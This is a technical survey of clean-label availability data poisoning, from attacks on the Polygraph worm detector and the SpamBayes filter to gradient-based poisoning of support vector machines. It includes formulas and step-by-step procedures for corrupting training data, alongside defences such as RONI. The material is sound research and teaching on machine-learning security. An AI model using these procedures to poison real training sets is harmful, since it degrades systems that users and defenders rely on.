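# Clean-Label Availability Poisoning: From Spam Filters and Support Vector Machines to Deep Networks

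## What a clean-label availability attack is

In a clean-label availability attack, the attacker tampers with a machine-learning model's training data so that the trained model does badly on ordinary inputs, yet every training example keeps a correct label. A label counts as correct if an independent annotator, looking at the tampered example on its own, would give it the same label. The attack is a form of data poisoning, which is any tampering with training data that aims to change the resulting model. According to the US standards agency NIST (2025), the first known poisoning attack dates from 2006 and targeted a system that learned to recognise internet worms. Attacks on spam filters followed in 2008, and later attacks targeted general-purpose statistical classifiers and then deep neural networks, mostly ones that classify images.

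A classifier is a function that takes an input, such as an email or a photograph, and returns one of a fixed set of classes. Its behaviour depends on adjustable numbers called parameters, and a deep network has millions of them. To train a classifier, a developer supplies labelled examples and a loss function, a formula that gives a low score when the classifier's output agrees with the label and a high score otherwise. Training is a search for the parameters with the lowest total loss over the examples. The training program usually searches by computing the gradient, which lists how fast the loss would rise if each parameter increased slightly. It then adjusts the parameters a little in the direction that lowers the loss, recomputes the gradient and repeats. Afterwards the developer measures test accuracy, the share of correct answers on examples not used in training.

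This all depends on the assumption that future inputs will come from the same distribution as the training set, which Barreno, Nelson and colleagues (2006) call stationarity in *Can Machine Learning Be Secure?*. A low loss on the training data is a reason to expect a low loss later only if this assumption holds. A poisoner breaks it by changing the training set.

In a deep network, the layers before the last usually serve as a feature extractor, which turns the input into a list of numbers (2,048 of them in one well-known image network). The last layer predicts the class using only that list. An attacker who cannot see the victim's network may train a substitute, called a surrogate model, design the poison against it, and hope that the poison also harms the victim's network.

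### Three attackers and a thousand photographs

Suppose a developer collects 1,000 labelled photographs from the web, 500 of cats and 500 of dogs, trains a classifier on them and tests it on 200 new photographs. If nobody has tampered with the training photographs, the classifier gets 190 of the 200 right, or 95%.

An availability attacker wants the classifier to fail on cats and dogs in general. She alters some or all of the 1,000 photographs, or adds a few of her own, and keeps the labels correct. She does nothing more after that, and the developer's test accuracy drops, perhaps as far as the 50% expected from random guessing.

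A targeted attacker wants the classifier to mislabel one particular photograph, for example to call a portrait of a certain dog a cat. He retouches a handful of cat photographs, which still plainly show cats. He does not have to change the portrait, but he must know in advance which picture it will be. Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Poison Frogs! Targeted Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks*, ran such an attack 1,099 times on a classifier of dogs and fish, with a different target each time. Overall accuracy fell from 99.5% by an average of 0.2 points and never by more than 0.4. Because the drop is so small, a developer cannot detect a targeted attack from overall performance, as Zhu (2019) points out in *Transferable Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Deep Neural Nets*.

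A backdoor attacker wants the model to classify any dog photograph as a cat if it has a small yellow square, called the trigger, in the corner. In the earliest backdoor attacks, the attacker added the trigger to training images and also changed their labels. In the clean-label variant, he leaves the labels alone and adds the square to photographs that already show cats. NIST notes that this usually takes more poisoned examples. At test time, he also has to get the square onto the dog photograph he wants misclassified. None of the developer's 200 test photographs has a yellow square, so accuracy on them doesn't change.

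| | Availability | Targeted | Backdoor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aim | Errors on cats and dogs in general | One chosen dog photograph comes out as "cat" | Any dog photograph with the yellow square comes out as "cat" |
| Change to the training data | Anything from a few added photographs to a faint pattern on all 1,000 | A handful of retouched cat photographs | A yellow square on some of the cat photographs |
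| Work at test time | None | None, but the attacker must know the photograph in advance | Put the square on the photograph |
| Test accuracy the developer sees | Well below 95% | About 95% | About 95% |

An availability attack can still do harm after it is discovered, although the bottom row makes such attacks look self-defeating. NIST says that routine monitoring of accuracy usually reveals them. *Wild Patterns Reloaded* (Cinà, Grosse and colleagues, 2022), a survey of poisoning research, goes further and calls an accuracy-lowering attack infeasible when someone else trains the model and hands it over finished, since the customer would reject it on the first check. But *The security of machine learning* (Barreno, Nelson and colleagues, 2010) describes a spammer who deliberately makes a filter block so much legitimate mail that the user notices and switches it off, which lets the advertisements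 through.

The check also depends on where the 200 test photographs come from. A developer who takes them from the same tampered collection may get a misleadingly good result, because they contain the same tampering as the training photographs.

### Integrity and availability

The terms come from computer security, where a system has integrity if attackers cannot reach what it protects and availability if legitimate users can keep using it. The 2010 paper by Barreno and colleagues classifies attacks on learning systems along three axes. The first, influence, separates causative attacks, which alter the training data, from exploratory attacks, which only exploit the finished classifier. The second, security violation, separates integrity attacks, in which hostile inputs get through as false negatives, from availability attacks, in which the system usually blocks harmless inputs as false positives.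 The third, specificity, ranges from attacks on one particular input to indiscriminate attacks on a broad class of inputs.

These axes are independent, which gives eight combinations, and one of them is a targeted availability attack. For example, a business owner might train a rival's spam filter to block a certain message but let the rest of the mail through. Current usage mostly omits this case. Cinà and colleagues classify indiscriminate poisoning as an availability violation, and targeted and backdoor poisoning as integrity violations, which merges specificity and security violation into a single distinction. NIST credits their framework with inspiring its own classification.

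The merger makes sense for photographs, because neither cats nor dogs are the hostile class and so "false positive" and "false negative" have no fixed meaning. It also has a precedent in the 2006 paper by Barreno and colleagues, which defined an availability attack as one that causes so many errors of both kinds that the system becomes effectively unusable. Availability still covers slightly more than accuracy (Cinà and colleagues mention "sponge" poisoning, which makes a model slow to answer), but nearly all of these attacks target accuracy.

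### The attacker's optimisation problem

Put into mathematics, the three aims differ by surprisingly little. Let $D$ be the training examples that the attacker leaves alone and $P_\delta$ the ones she controls, after she has applied a set of changes $\delta$. Let $V$ be a set of clean examples that stand in for ordinary inputs, and $L(S,\theta)$ the loss of a classifier with parameters $\theta$ on a set $S$. In a slightly simplified version of the formula that Cinà and colleagues give, the availability attacker solves

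$$\max_{\delta \in \Delta} \; L(V, \theta^{*}) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \theta^{*} \in \arg\min_{\theta} \; L(D \cup P_\delta, \theta).$$

The constraint on the right is the developer's training run, which finds the parameters $\theta^{*}$ that best fit the poisoned data. On the left, the attacker picks her changes from a permitted set $\Delta$ so that these parameters do as badly as possible on clean data. This is a bilevel problem, one optimisation nested inside another. The attack is clean-label because each member of $P_\delta$ has the form $(x_i + \delta_i,\, y_i)$, an altered input with its original label. If the attacker may also change $y_i$, the same formula describes a dirty-label attack.

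A targeted attacker keeps the constraint and changes the objective to

$$\min_{\delta \in \Delta} \; L(V, \theta^{*}) + L(T, \theta^{*}),$$

where $T$ contains the chosen dog portrait with the label "cat". *Have You Poisoned My Data?*, a paper on defences, has the same ingredient: *Have You Poisoned My Data?* (2024) describes the targeted attacker as minimising the loss between the target and the label of the class from which the poisons come. For a backdoor, $T$ holds dog photographs with the yellow square on them, again under the label "cat", and nothing else changes. So the loss on clean data, $L(V,\theta^{*})$, appears in all three problems. An availability attacker drives it up, while the other two hold it down, and in doing so they keep the attack out of sight.

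The availability version sets the attacker an awkward task. Training lowers the loss on cats and dogs, and she needs the result of that training to have a high loss on other cats and dogs from the same source. Cinà and colleagues single out this conflict between the inner and outer goals as what makes the problem hard. There is also the cost. To improve the poison step by step she needs the slope of the outer loss with respect to her changes, which the chain rule gives as

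$$\nabla_\delta L(V,\theta^{*}) = \left(\frac{\partial \theta^{*}}{\partial \delta}\right)^{\!\top} \nabla_\theta L(V,\theta^{*}).$$

The factor on the far right is an ordinary gradient, the kind every training program computes. The matrix in front of it is the difficult part, since its entries measure how the fully trained parameters would shift if one pixel of one poisoned photograph changed. If the photographs are 32 by 32 pixels in three colours and the attacker alters all 1,000, then $\delta$ contains about three million numbers, and each new setting of them in principle requires a complete training run. *MetaPoison* (2020), a paper on targeted attacks, calls the exact problem intractable for deep networks. Much of the later research consists of ways to avoid computing that matrix exactly.

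### What counts as a correct label

The term "correct label" can mean two different things. A spammer who wants to ruin a filter can send real spam with ordinary words pasted into it. The recipient marks the message as spam, and that label is correct however many words the spammer adds, because the message is still spam. When Barreno and colleagues attacked the filter SpamBayes, they assumed that every attack email would enter the training set as spam, and some of those emails contained an entire dictionary.

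To poison a photograph, the attacker slightly changes the pixels of a real picture of, say, a cat, and relies on a person still seeing a cat. Shafahi and colleagues require only that the labels look right to an expert observer, but a large enough change will make the annotator hesitate, or at least wonder what happened to the picture. Image attacks therefore limit the size of the change, which is unnecessary for attacks that use real spam.

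A third definition, from NIST, is based on what the attacker can control. Under its "label limit", the attacker controls the training examples but not their labels. NIST's example is malware detection, where anyone can submit a file to a threat-intelligence platform, and antivirus signatures or some other outside process supply the label. This condition doesn't guarantee that the labels are correct. The outside process may mislabel a file, perhaps because the attacker designed it to be mislabelled, and the attacker will still have respected the label limit. An availability attack that works by fooling the labeller is still a dirty-label attack. Better labelling is an obvious remedy for it, but does nothing against an attack whose labels are all correct.

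In each case, the attack is appealing in practice because the attacker needs no accomplice among the people who assemble the dataset. As Shafahi and colleagues observe, she can leave her pictures on the web and wait for a scraper to collect them.

### How many examples, and how much change

An attack has two budgets, and its results are hard to interpret without knowing both. The poison fraction is the share of the training set that the attacker adds or alters. For example, 30 of the 1,000 photographs would be 3%. Cinà and colleagues count anything up to 10% as small and up to 30% as medium. The perturbation budget, written $\varepsilon$, is the largest change allowed to any one example. Barreno and colleagues considered both quantities in 2010, when they wrote that it matters what fraction of the data an attacker controls "and to what extent".

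For images, $\varepsilon$ usually caps the change to each colour value of each pixel. A common setting, also used in *Perturbation-Induced Linearization* (Liu, Chen and Zhang, 2026), is 8/255. Computers commonly store each colour value as a whole number from 0 to 255, so this allows a shift of up to eight steps in either direction, about 3% of the range. Some researchers instead cap the overall size of the change, measured as the square root of the sum of the squared changes, at 1 on a scale where colour values run from 0 to 1. If spread evenly over the 3,072 values of a 32-by-32 colour image, a change of that size would shift each value by between four and five steps, but the attacker can concentrate it in fewer pixels.

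Earlier attacks on spam filters and simple classifiers used few examples and edited them freely. The attacks that have lowered a deep network's accuracy the most tend to change every training image, but only faintly. Barreno and colleagues remark that it is hard to see how a learner could learn anything useful if an attacker had arbitrary control of all its data. The result for deep networks is not trivial because $\varepsilon$ is small, so pictures of cats and dogs still look like cats and dogs even though the network fails to learn the two classes from them.

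Needing access to every picture is "a very demanding setting", according to Cinà and colleagues, because developers gather data from many people and an outsider can rarely reach most of it. The owner of the photographs does have that access to their own pictures. Liu and colleagues consider an artist or ordinary user who adds the perturbation before posting pictures online so that nobody can profitably train on them. But they find that perturbing only part of a dataset cannot substantially reduce test accuracy, so an owner whose pictures make up a small part of a large scraped collection should not expect to spoil the model.

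### One attack, many names

The literature has no settled name for these attacks. *Data Poisoning in Deep Learning* (Zhao, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) treats "untargeted", "indiscriminate" and "availability" attack as synonyms. For the version that perturbs a whole image dataset, Liu and colleagues collect further names from other papers, including "generalization attacks" (the model fails to generalise to clean data), "delusive attacks" and "perturbative availability poisons". *Learning to Confuse* (2019) uses the term "training time adversarial data". Liu and colleagues prefer "unlearnable examples", which presents the technique more favourably, as a data owner's self-defence. They call the person who perturbs the data the "defender" and the person who trains on it the "attacker", whereas most of the security literature calls the person who tampers with the data the attacker. The underlying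 bilevel problem is the same, except that $D$ is empty because the owner has perturbed all the data.

Shafahi and colleagues introduced the term "clean-label" in 2018 for targeted attacks, and *MetaPoison* also applies it to work that Koh and Liang published in 2017. *Have You Poisoned My Data?* uses "clean label attacks" as shorthand for attacks that have a predefined target, need no trigger and do not degrade the model's performance, a definition that excludes availability attacks. Zhao and colleagues use the term for any attack that changes inputs and preserves their labels, whatever its aim, which is the more useful sense. The idea is older than the term and goes back at least to 2006, when Newsome, Karp and Song, in *Paragraph*, called an adversary "delusive" if it gives a learning system only correctly labelled examples and still prevents it from learning.

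## Correctly labelled poison in worm detectors and spam filters

Newsome and colleagues tested their "delusive" adversary on Polygraph, a system they had built a year earlier to detect computer worms, which are programs that spread across a network without anyone's help. Polygraph learns from two pools of network messages, one malicious and one innocuous, and produces a signature, a rule that a firewall uses to block later messages. Polygraph builds this rule from tokens, which are short strings of bytes.

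A separate system must sort the messages into the two pools before Polygraph can learn from them. One method, which takes little computation, treats everything that arrives at an unused decoy machine as malicious. Another takes more computation because it runs each message on a monitored server and checks whether the message takes control of the software.

In the same year, Perdisci, Dagon and colleagues described an attack on Polygraph in *Misleading Worm Signature Generators Using Deliberate Noise Injection*. The attacker sends a harmless decoy with each real sample, and both end up in the malicious pool. Polygraph's designers had reported that it could cope with a pool that was 80% noise, but they meant accidental noise, which has little in common with the real samples. Each decoy shares some rare strings with the sample it accompanies but lacks the strings that all real samples share.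 Polygraph therefore tends to group each sample with its decoy and fails to isolate the strings common to all real samples. With one decoy per sample, or 50% noise, all three of Polygraph's learning algorithms failed together in 44% of 45 runs. With two decoys per sample, the figure was 62%.

The decoys are harmless messages labelled malicious, so this is a dirty-label attack, and the resource-intensive sorting method stops it. Newsome and colleagues assumed that the defender had already used that method. In their main attacks, every sample in the malicious pool really is malicious.

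### Red herrings

The simplest of Polygraph's algorithms, the conjunction learner, builds a signature from every token that appears in all the malicious samples, and blocks only messages that contain all of those tokens. The signature always includes the tokens that an attack needs, but it also includes any others that the samples share. Because the attacker writes the samples, they can add unnecessary tokens to the signature by putting them in every sample.

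In the randomised red herring attack, she picks $\alpha$ meaningless tokens and includes each of them in each sample with probability $p$. The chance that a given token turns up in all of the first $s$ samples is $p^s$, so the signature picks up about $\alpha p^s$ useless tokens. A new malicious message matches the signature only if it happens to contain every one of them. The expected false-negative rate, the share of new malicious messages that get through, is therefore

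$$F = 1 - p^{\,\alpha p^{s}}.$$

With $\alpha = 400$, $p = 0.995$ and $s = 200$, $p^s$ is about 0.367, and the signature contains about 147 red herrings. A new message has all 147 with probability $0.995^{147}$, or about 0.48, so the signature misses 52% of malicious messages even though the learner has seen 200 correctly labelled examples. The formula uses the average number of red herrings as an exponent, but the exact calculation also gives 52%. Newsome and colleagues ran the attack against their own implementation of the learner, and the measured rates agreed with the formula.

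The attacker has to choose $p$ with some care. A high value gets more red herrings into the signature, but it also makes each of them likelier to appear in later messages, which helps the defender. Setting the derivative to zero gives the best choice for a given number of samples, $p = e^{-1/s}$. The formula gives these miss rates for 400 red herrings:

| Samples seen | $p = 0.9$ | $p = 0.995$ | $p = 0.999$ |
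|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | nearly 100% | 85% | 33% |
| 100 | 0.1% | 70% | 30% |
| 200 | about 0% | 52% | 28% |
| 500 | about 0% | 15% | 22% |

In the dropped red herring variant, the attacker first includes all 400 tokens in every sample. Once a signature is in use, she leaves out one token, and the signature no longer matches anything she sends. The learner eventually receives a sample without that token and corrects the signature, and she then leaves out another. The miss rate stays at 100% until she runs out of tokens. The drawback is that she has to find out when each new signature appears.

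Newsome and colleagues then simulated an outbreak among a million vulnerable machines. They assumed, in the defender's favour, that the learner immediately recognises each worm sample it collects and that a corrected signature reaches everyone instantly. Without the attack, the worm infects 4,990 machines, or 0.5%, before the learner has the five samples it needs. (The paper also prints this as ".0499%", which misplaces the decimal point.) With randomised red herrings at $p = 0.999$ the worm infects 30.5% of the machines, and with dropped red herrings 33%. In this model, the worm infects roughly 1,000 more machines for each sample the learner collects while its signature is useless, so 400 useless signatures in a row are enough for the worm to infect a third of the machines.

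A red herring predicts the label in the training pool but not afterwards, like the shortcuts that researchers later studied in deep networks. The attack depends heavily on the conjunction learner keeping every token shared by all the malicious samples. Hamsa, a rival system, stops adding tokens once its signature rarely matches innocuous traffic. After 100 samples with $p = 0.995$, Hamsa missed 5% of malicious messages, while Polygraph missed 70%.

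Red herrings also cause the detector only to miss malicious messages, not to block harmless ones, so later authors class the attack as a violation of integrity. The attack that Newsome and colleagues devised for Polygraph's other main learner is closer to an availability attack, as this report uses the term.

### Why a Bayes learner resists, and how it fails

That learner is a naive Bayes classifier, which does not need to find every token in a message to block it. For each token, it divides the share of malicious samples that contain the token by the share of innocuous samples that do. It ignores tokens that are no more common in malicious samples than in innocuous ones, multiplies the ratios for the remaining tokens in a message, and blocks the message if the product exceeds a threshold.

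Red herrings fail here because Polygraph sets the threshold using only the innocuous pool, picking a value that wrongly blocks no more than a small, fixed percentage of it. Tokens that never occur in innocuous traffic don't change that value. They push the malicious samples further above the threshold, and when the attacker drops them, the scores fall back to what they would have been without them. An alternative rule would set the threshold as high as possible while still catching every malicious sample. This would keep false alarms to a minimum, but the attacker could then escape by dropping a single token.

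To get round this, the correlated outlier attack uses tokens that also occur in innocuous traffic. Suppose ten tokens occur together in 5% of innocuous messages and nowhere else in that pool. The attacker puts three of the ten, chosen at random, into each malicious sample. Each token now appears in 30% of malicious samples and 5% of innocuous ones, a ratio of 6. A malicious sample gains a factor of $6^3 = 216$ from its three tokens, while an innocuous message with all ten gains $6^{10}$, or about 60 million. If the malicious sample's genuine telltale features occur in one innocuous message in 100,000, they contribute another factor of 100,000, for a total of about 22 million. The innocuous message still scores nearly three times as high as the malicious one.

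In general, let $\beta$ be the fraction of the $\alpha$ tokens that each malicious sample contains, $q$ the share of innocuous messages that contain any given one of them, and $w$ the share that contain the genuine features. The attack works when

$$q < \beta \quad \text{and} \quad \left(\frac{\beta}{q}\right)^{-(1-\beta)\alpha} \le w.$$

In the example, the left side of the second condition is $6^{-7}$, so the genuine features need to occur in only about one in 280,000 innocuous messages.

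No threshold can now separate the two classes. The detector must either block the 5% of innocuous messages that contain the ten tokens or let all the malicious messages through. More training data does not help, because new samples have the same proportions as the old ones, whereas red herrings eventually stop working. The ten tokens always arrive together, so they are a single piece of evidence, but a naive Bayes learner treats tokens as independent and counts that evidence ten times. Newsome and colleagues thought that learners without the independence assumption might be vulnerable too.

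They calculated the range of token frequencies for which this attack would succeed, but did not run it against a working detector. The range was wide, which matters because the attacker cannot see the innocuous pool and has to guess. Venkataraman, Blum and Song (2008), in *Limits of Learning-Based Signature Generation with Adversaries*, later proved lower bounds on the number of mistakes that any pattern-extracting algorithm must make against such an adversary. The proofs rest on common assumptions about how these systems work, so Polygraph's weakness was not just due to careless design.

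### From worms to spam

Newsome and colleagues suggested that a spammer could use the same trick by writing spam with the vocabulary of, say, a job-offer letter. If the recipient marks the message as spam, the filter may start to block real job offers. A recipient who foresees this may hesitate to mark the message as spam.

Stern, Mason and Shepherd (2004) tested a simpler version of the attack in *A Linguistics-Based Attack on Personalised Statistical E-mail Classifiers*, two years before the worm attacks that NIST lists as the first known case of poisoning. They used 2,412 legitimate emails and 481 spam emails. To every spam email, in both training and testing, they added 102 words drawn at random from a list of the thousand most common in English. All the labels stayed correct. The filter's precision, the share of blocked messages that really were spam, fell from 85% to 67%. It still caught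 all the spam, but these figures imply that it blocked about 10% of legitimate mail, up from about 4%. The precision of a filter that discarded uninformative words fell less, from 94% to 84%.

Stern and colleagues doubted that anyone would mount this attack. Spam with the extra words was slightly easier to catch, so a spammer who left the poisoning to competitors would get more mail delivered than those competitors. The attack would work only if most large spammers cooperated, and a filter already trained on years of clean mail would change only slowly. Graham-Cumming (2006), in *Does Bayesian poisoning exist?*, reviewed this and several other attacks and judged poisoning real but "either impractical or defeatable".

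### A dictionary in every email

*Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter* (Nelson, Barreno and colleagues, 2008) showed that a single attacker could succeed with far fewer messages by making each one very large. The attack targeted SpamBayes, a free filter with over 700,000 downloads. The paper assumed that the attacker can write the body of an email but not its headers, and that the victim always trains on the attack emails as spam, since they "genuinely are spam".

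SpamBayes gives each word $w$ a score between 0 (typical of legitimate mail, or "ham") and 1 (typical of spam):

$$P_S(w) = \frac{a_w}{a_w + b_w}.$$

Here $a_w$ is the share of the spam emails in the training set that contain the word, and $b_w$ is the share of the ham emails that do. Suppose the training set has 5,000 emails of each kind, and a certain word appears in ten ham emails and no spam. Its score is 0. Now the attacker sends 101 emails that contain it. The number of spam emails rises to 5,101, and the score becomes

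$$\frac{101/5101}{101/5101 + 10/5000} \approx \frac{0.0198}{0.0218} \approx 0.91.$$

So a word that had been good evidence of legitimate mail is now good evidence of spam. The same attack hardly changes the score of a common word. If the word appeared in 2,500 ham emails and 1,000 spam emails, its score rises only from 0.29 to 0.30. The attack mainly affects the many rarer words, such as technical terms and place names, and dictionary words that the training set did not contain. SpamBayes blends each raw score with a prior value, which has more weight when few emails contain the word. An unseen word would ordinarily get just the prior, but after the attack it scores close to 1.

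To classify an email, SpamBayes takes up to 150 words with scores furthest from 0.5 and combines them with a statistical test into one message score. By default, it labels the message ham if the score is at most 0.15, spam if it is above 0.9, and "unsure" in between. Raising one word's score never lowers the message score, and adding a word to an attack email doesn't change the scores of other words. An attacker who knows nothing about the victim's mail should therefore include every possible word. Nelson and colleagues approximated this attack with either a dictionary of 98,568 English words or the 90,000 most common words in a collection of postings from Usenet, an early network of discussion groups. They also simulated an attack with every possible word as a theoretical limit.

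Nelson and colleagues trained the filter on 10,000 emails, half of them spam, and added the attack emails. With 101 attack emails, about 1% of the training set, the Usenet version made SpamBayes misclassify 36% of legitimate messages. The dictionary version did less harm because it lacks the slang and misspellings found in real emails. The researchers considered the filter useless at that level of poisoning under every version, since a user who has to search the spam folder for real mail gains nothing from the filter.

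The 1% figure counts messages, but the poison makes up about three quarters of the training data when counted by word. The paper reports that 204 attack emails, or 2% of the messages, contain 6.4 times as many tokens as the whole original dataset in the Usenet attack and 7 times as many in the dictionary attack. Half as many emails would still contain more than three times as many tokens as the original dataset. Mason (2008), in *interesting paper*, a post to the SpamBayes mailing list, suggested limiting the number of tokens that the filter learns from any one message. Mason, a co-author of the 2004 study, also remarked that he had not seen spammers use such attacks in the four years since.

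Barreno (2008) acknowledges in *Evaluating the Security of Machine Learning Algorithms* that the attack closely resembles the correlated outlier. One difference is that Polygraph's Bayes learner ignores tokens typical of harmless traffic, while SpamBayes counts them in a message's favour. The attacker can therefore do more damage to SpamBayes, because a poisoned word stops counting in a message's favour and starts counting against it.

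### Blocking one email

Nelson and colleagues also tried a focused attack, which aims to block one particular legitimate email. For example, a contractor who wants a rival's bid to land in the customer's spam folder could send the customer spam that mentions the rival's name, products and staff. This is a rare case of a targeted availability attack. The attacker needs only a guess at the email's words rather than a dictionary.

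The attacker's guess doesn't need to be very accurate. With 300 attack emails added to an inbox of 5,000, an attacker who guessed 30% of the words changed the classification of 60% of the target emails. The spam scores of the words she guesses rise a lot. The scores of the words she misses fall slightly, because the total number of spam emails has gone up, but too little to offset this rise. With only 100 attack emails and half the words guessed, the filter misclassified the target 32% of the time. These percentages are rough because the experiment used 20 target emails.

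### Reject On Negative Impact

Nelson and colleagues proposed a defence called Reject On Negative Impact (RONI), which tests each new email before the filter may learn from it. The defender trains one small filter without the email and another with it, then compares their accuracy on a set of messages with known labels. If the email makes the filter much less accurate, the defender discards it. The decision depends on this effect and not on the email's label, so labelling an attack email correctly does not protect it.

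In the first trial, the small filters learned from 20 messages and faced a test of 50. Every dictionary email cost the filter at least 6.8 correctly classified ham messages on average, and no ordinary spam email cost it more than 4.4. A cut-off between the two caught all the attack emails and no others. In 2010 Barreno and colleagues repeated the test with larger sets and a cut-off based on how much ordinary emails vary. They poisoned inboxes of about 1,000 messages at a rate of 1%, and measured how much legitimate mail the filter still classified as ham:

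| Attack | Without RONI | With RONI |
|---|---|---|
| Every possible word | 4.6% | 95% |
| English dictionary | 66% | 95% |
| Usenet words | 47% | 95% |
| Focused, 10% of words guessed (target email only) | 78% | 79% |
| Focused, 50% guessed | 5.8% | 19% |
| Focused, all guessed | 0% | 21% |

RONI rejected every dictionary attack email. It removed only 7% of the focused attack emails when the attacker guessed a tenth of the target message's words, and 25% when the attacker knew them all. Most got through because a focused attack harms a single future message, which usually has little in common with the messages RONI tests on.

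The defence has drawbacks even when nobody attacks. It rejected about 3% of clean mail, and accuracy on ham fell from 97% to 95%. Accuracy on spam rose from 80% to 87%, perhaps because training on some ordinary emails makes the filter less accurate. Training took about a hundred times as long, since the defender has to train several filters for every message. Barreno and colleagues also worried that RONI would reject the first examples of a new kind of spam, which may look more like ham than like earlier spam.

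Nelson and colleagues also tried a defence that needed less computation: resetting the thresholds for "ham" and "spam" after each round of training. The idea was that an attack that raises all message scores together may leave their order intact. With this defence, no ham was classified as spam, but almost all the spam became "unsure", even at 1% poison.

RONI works so well against dictionary attacks because each attack email does a lot of damage by itself. *When Does Machine Learning FAIL?* (2018) confirmed that RONI generally stops indiscriminate attacks, but found that a targeted attacker could get past it with examples that each do little harm. An availability attacker could presumably do the same by spreading the damage over many mild examples, but would need to control a larger share of the training set.

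## Support vector machines and linear models: from flipped labels to altered features

Researchers designed the attacks on Polygraph and SpamBayes by hand to exploit the way each program scored tokens. From about 2011, researchers also studied attacks on the support vector machine (SVM), a general-purpose classifier. Training an SVM means solving an optimisation problem with well-understood mathematics, so an attacker can calculate how the trained classifier would change if she moved one training example slightly. A computer can then search for the most damaging position for that example.

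### The margin and the hinge loss

A linear SVM computes a score $f(x) = w \cdot x + b$ by multiplying each number in an input $x$ by a weight in $w$, then adding the results and an offset $b$. It predicts class $+1$ if the score is positive and class $-1$ if it is negative. The inputs with a score of zero form the decision boundary, which is a straight line if each input consists of two numbers.

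Many boundaries may separate the same training examples. The SVM picks the one with the widest empty strip around it, called the margin. The edges of the strip are the places where the score is exactly $+1$ or $-1$, and its width is $2/\lVert w \rVert$, so small weights mean a wide margin. Real classes overlap, however, and the SVM therefore tolerates examples inside the strip or on the wrong side of it, at a price called the hinge loss:

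$$\ell(x,y) = \max\bigl(0,\; 1 - y f(x)\bigr).$$

An example with the label $+1$ costs nothing if its score is 2, costs 0.6 if its score is 0.4, and costs 4 if its score is $-3$. The price has no upper limit, although a wrong answer counts only once in the error rate. Training minimises

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\lVert w \rVert^2 + C \sum_i \ell(x_i, y_i),$$

where the constant $C$ sets how much violations matter compared with a wide margin.

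The solution has the form $w = \sum_i \alpha_i y_i x_i$, a weighted sum of training examples in which each $\alpha_i$ lies between 0 and $C$. Examples outside the strip on their correct side have $\alpha_i = 0$, and the classifier would be the same without them. Examples on an edge have intermediate values, and examples that incur a hinge loss have $\alpha_i = C$. The examples with non-zero values are the support vectors.

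This makes the attack harder for a poisoner who must label her examples correctly. If she adds an ordinary handwritten 7 with the label "7", it will probably land outside the strip and change nothing, whereas the same image labeled "1" lands on the wrong side and has the greatest possible influence.

### Moving one mislabelled example

The simplest way to exploit this is to flip labels and leave the inputs alone. *Support Vector Machines Under Adversarial Label Noise* (Biggio, Nelson and Laskov, 2011) studied SVMs under such attacks and proposed a defence that corrects the matrix of similarities between training examples. Finding the best set of labels to flip is hard because there are so many combinations. There are about 75 million ways to flip five labels out of 100, so attackers use shortcuts instead of trying them all.

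A year later, Biggio, Nelson and Laskov (2012), in *Poisoning Attacks against Support Vector Machines*, let the attacker change the input as well. (Nelson had also led the SpamBayes study.) Their attacker adds one example $x_c$ with a label $y_c$ that she fixes in advance. She knows the learning algorithm and the training set, which the researchers call generally unrealistic, although she could use a substitute set from the same source. She also has $m$ clean validation examples, and she looks for the input that maximises the hinge loss on them:

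$$\max_{x_c}\; L(x_c) = \sum_{k=1}^{m} \max\bigl(0,\; 1 - y_k f_{x_c}(x_k)\bigr).$$

Here $f_{x_c}$ is the SVM trained with the attack point included. This is the bilevel problem from the first section with a single poisoned example. The loss surface has many local maxima, so the attacker uses gradient ascent and accepts whichever one she reaches.

To find the gradient, she needs to know how the trained SVM changes when $x_c$ moves. Every example on an edge of the margin satisfies $y_i f(x_i) = 1$, so when $x_c$ moves a little, the values $\alpha_i$ and the offset $b$ must shift to keep these equations true. As long as no example moves from one group to another (outside the margin, on its edge, or violating it), the solution changes smoothly, and differentiating the equations gives the rate of change.

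Let $K(x_i,x_j)$ be the similarity of two inputs. For a linear SVM this is their dot product, but other choices, called kernels, produce curved boundaries. Write $Q_{ij} = y_i y_j K(x_i,x_j)$, and let the subscript $s$ stand for the examples on the edges. Differentiation gives the linear system

$$\begin{bmatrix} 0 & y_s^{\top} \\ y_s & Q_{ss} \end{bmatrix}
\begin{bmatrix} \partial b/\partial x_c \\ \partial \alpha_s/\partial x_c \end{bmatrix}
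= -\,\alpha_c \begin{bmatrix} 0 \\ \partial Q_{sc}/\partial x_c \end{bmatrix}.$$

There is one equation for each example on an edge, plus one more, because the $\alpha_i$ of the two classes must balance. In a small problem a computer solves this almost instantly. The chain rule then gives the gradient of the validation loss:

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial x_c} = -\sum_{k \,:\, \ell_k > 0} \left( Q_{ks}\frac{\partial \alpha_s}{\partial x_c} + \alpha_c \frac{\partial Q_{kc}}{\partial x_c} + y_k \frac{\partial b}{\partial x_c} \right).$$

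The sum covers only the validation examples with positive loss. Its first and last terms describe how the rest of the SVM readjusts, and the middle term is the direct effect of the attack point. This gives the attacker the matrix of derivatives from the first section without retraining the SVM for every pixel.

The whole attack goes as follows:

1. Copy an example of one class and give it the label of the other.
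2. Update the SVM to include this attack point, starting from the solution on the clean data.
3. Compute the gradient of the validation loss.
4. Move the attack point a small, fixed distance in that direction.
5. Repeat from step 2 until a move raises the validation loss by less than a preset amount.

The steps have to be small because the formula fails when an example changes group. Attackers often speed up gradient ascent by trying several step lengths, but here updating the SVM for each trial would take a lot of computation. The search also stops if the attack point moves outside the margin on its own label's side, because $\alpha_c$ is then zero, which makes every term of the gradient zero. With a linear SVM, the loss can keep rising as the point moves further away, so the attacker also has to set a maximum distance from the ordinary data.

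Biggio and colleagues first tested the gradient search on two clusters of 25 points each in a plane. They computed the loss for every position of the attack point within a square and compared this map with the path of the search. The search found a good peak in the loss with both straight and curved boundaries. In the straight case, it ended in a corner of the permitted area.

They then trained linear SVMs on MNIST, a standard collection of 28-by-28-pixel images of handwritten digits, to tell apart 7 and 1, 9 and 8, or 4 and 0. They used 100 training images and 500 validation images for each pair. In the runs they show, a single attack image raised the error rate from 2–5% to 15–20%. Each run began with a random label flip, and the later steps did much more damage than the flip alone. Adding more attack images, optimised one after another, caused steadily more errors, though the results varied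 a lot between runs.

The gradient moved each attack image towards the class of its false label. The lower part of a 7 labelled "1" straightened until it looked more like a 1, the bottom of a 9 labelled "8" grew rounder, and a 4 labelled "0" gained a ring of noise. The researchers didn't test whether a person would eventually accept the false labels, and the method doesn't require it.

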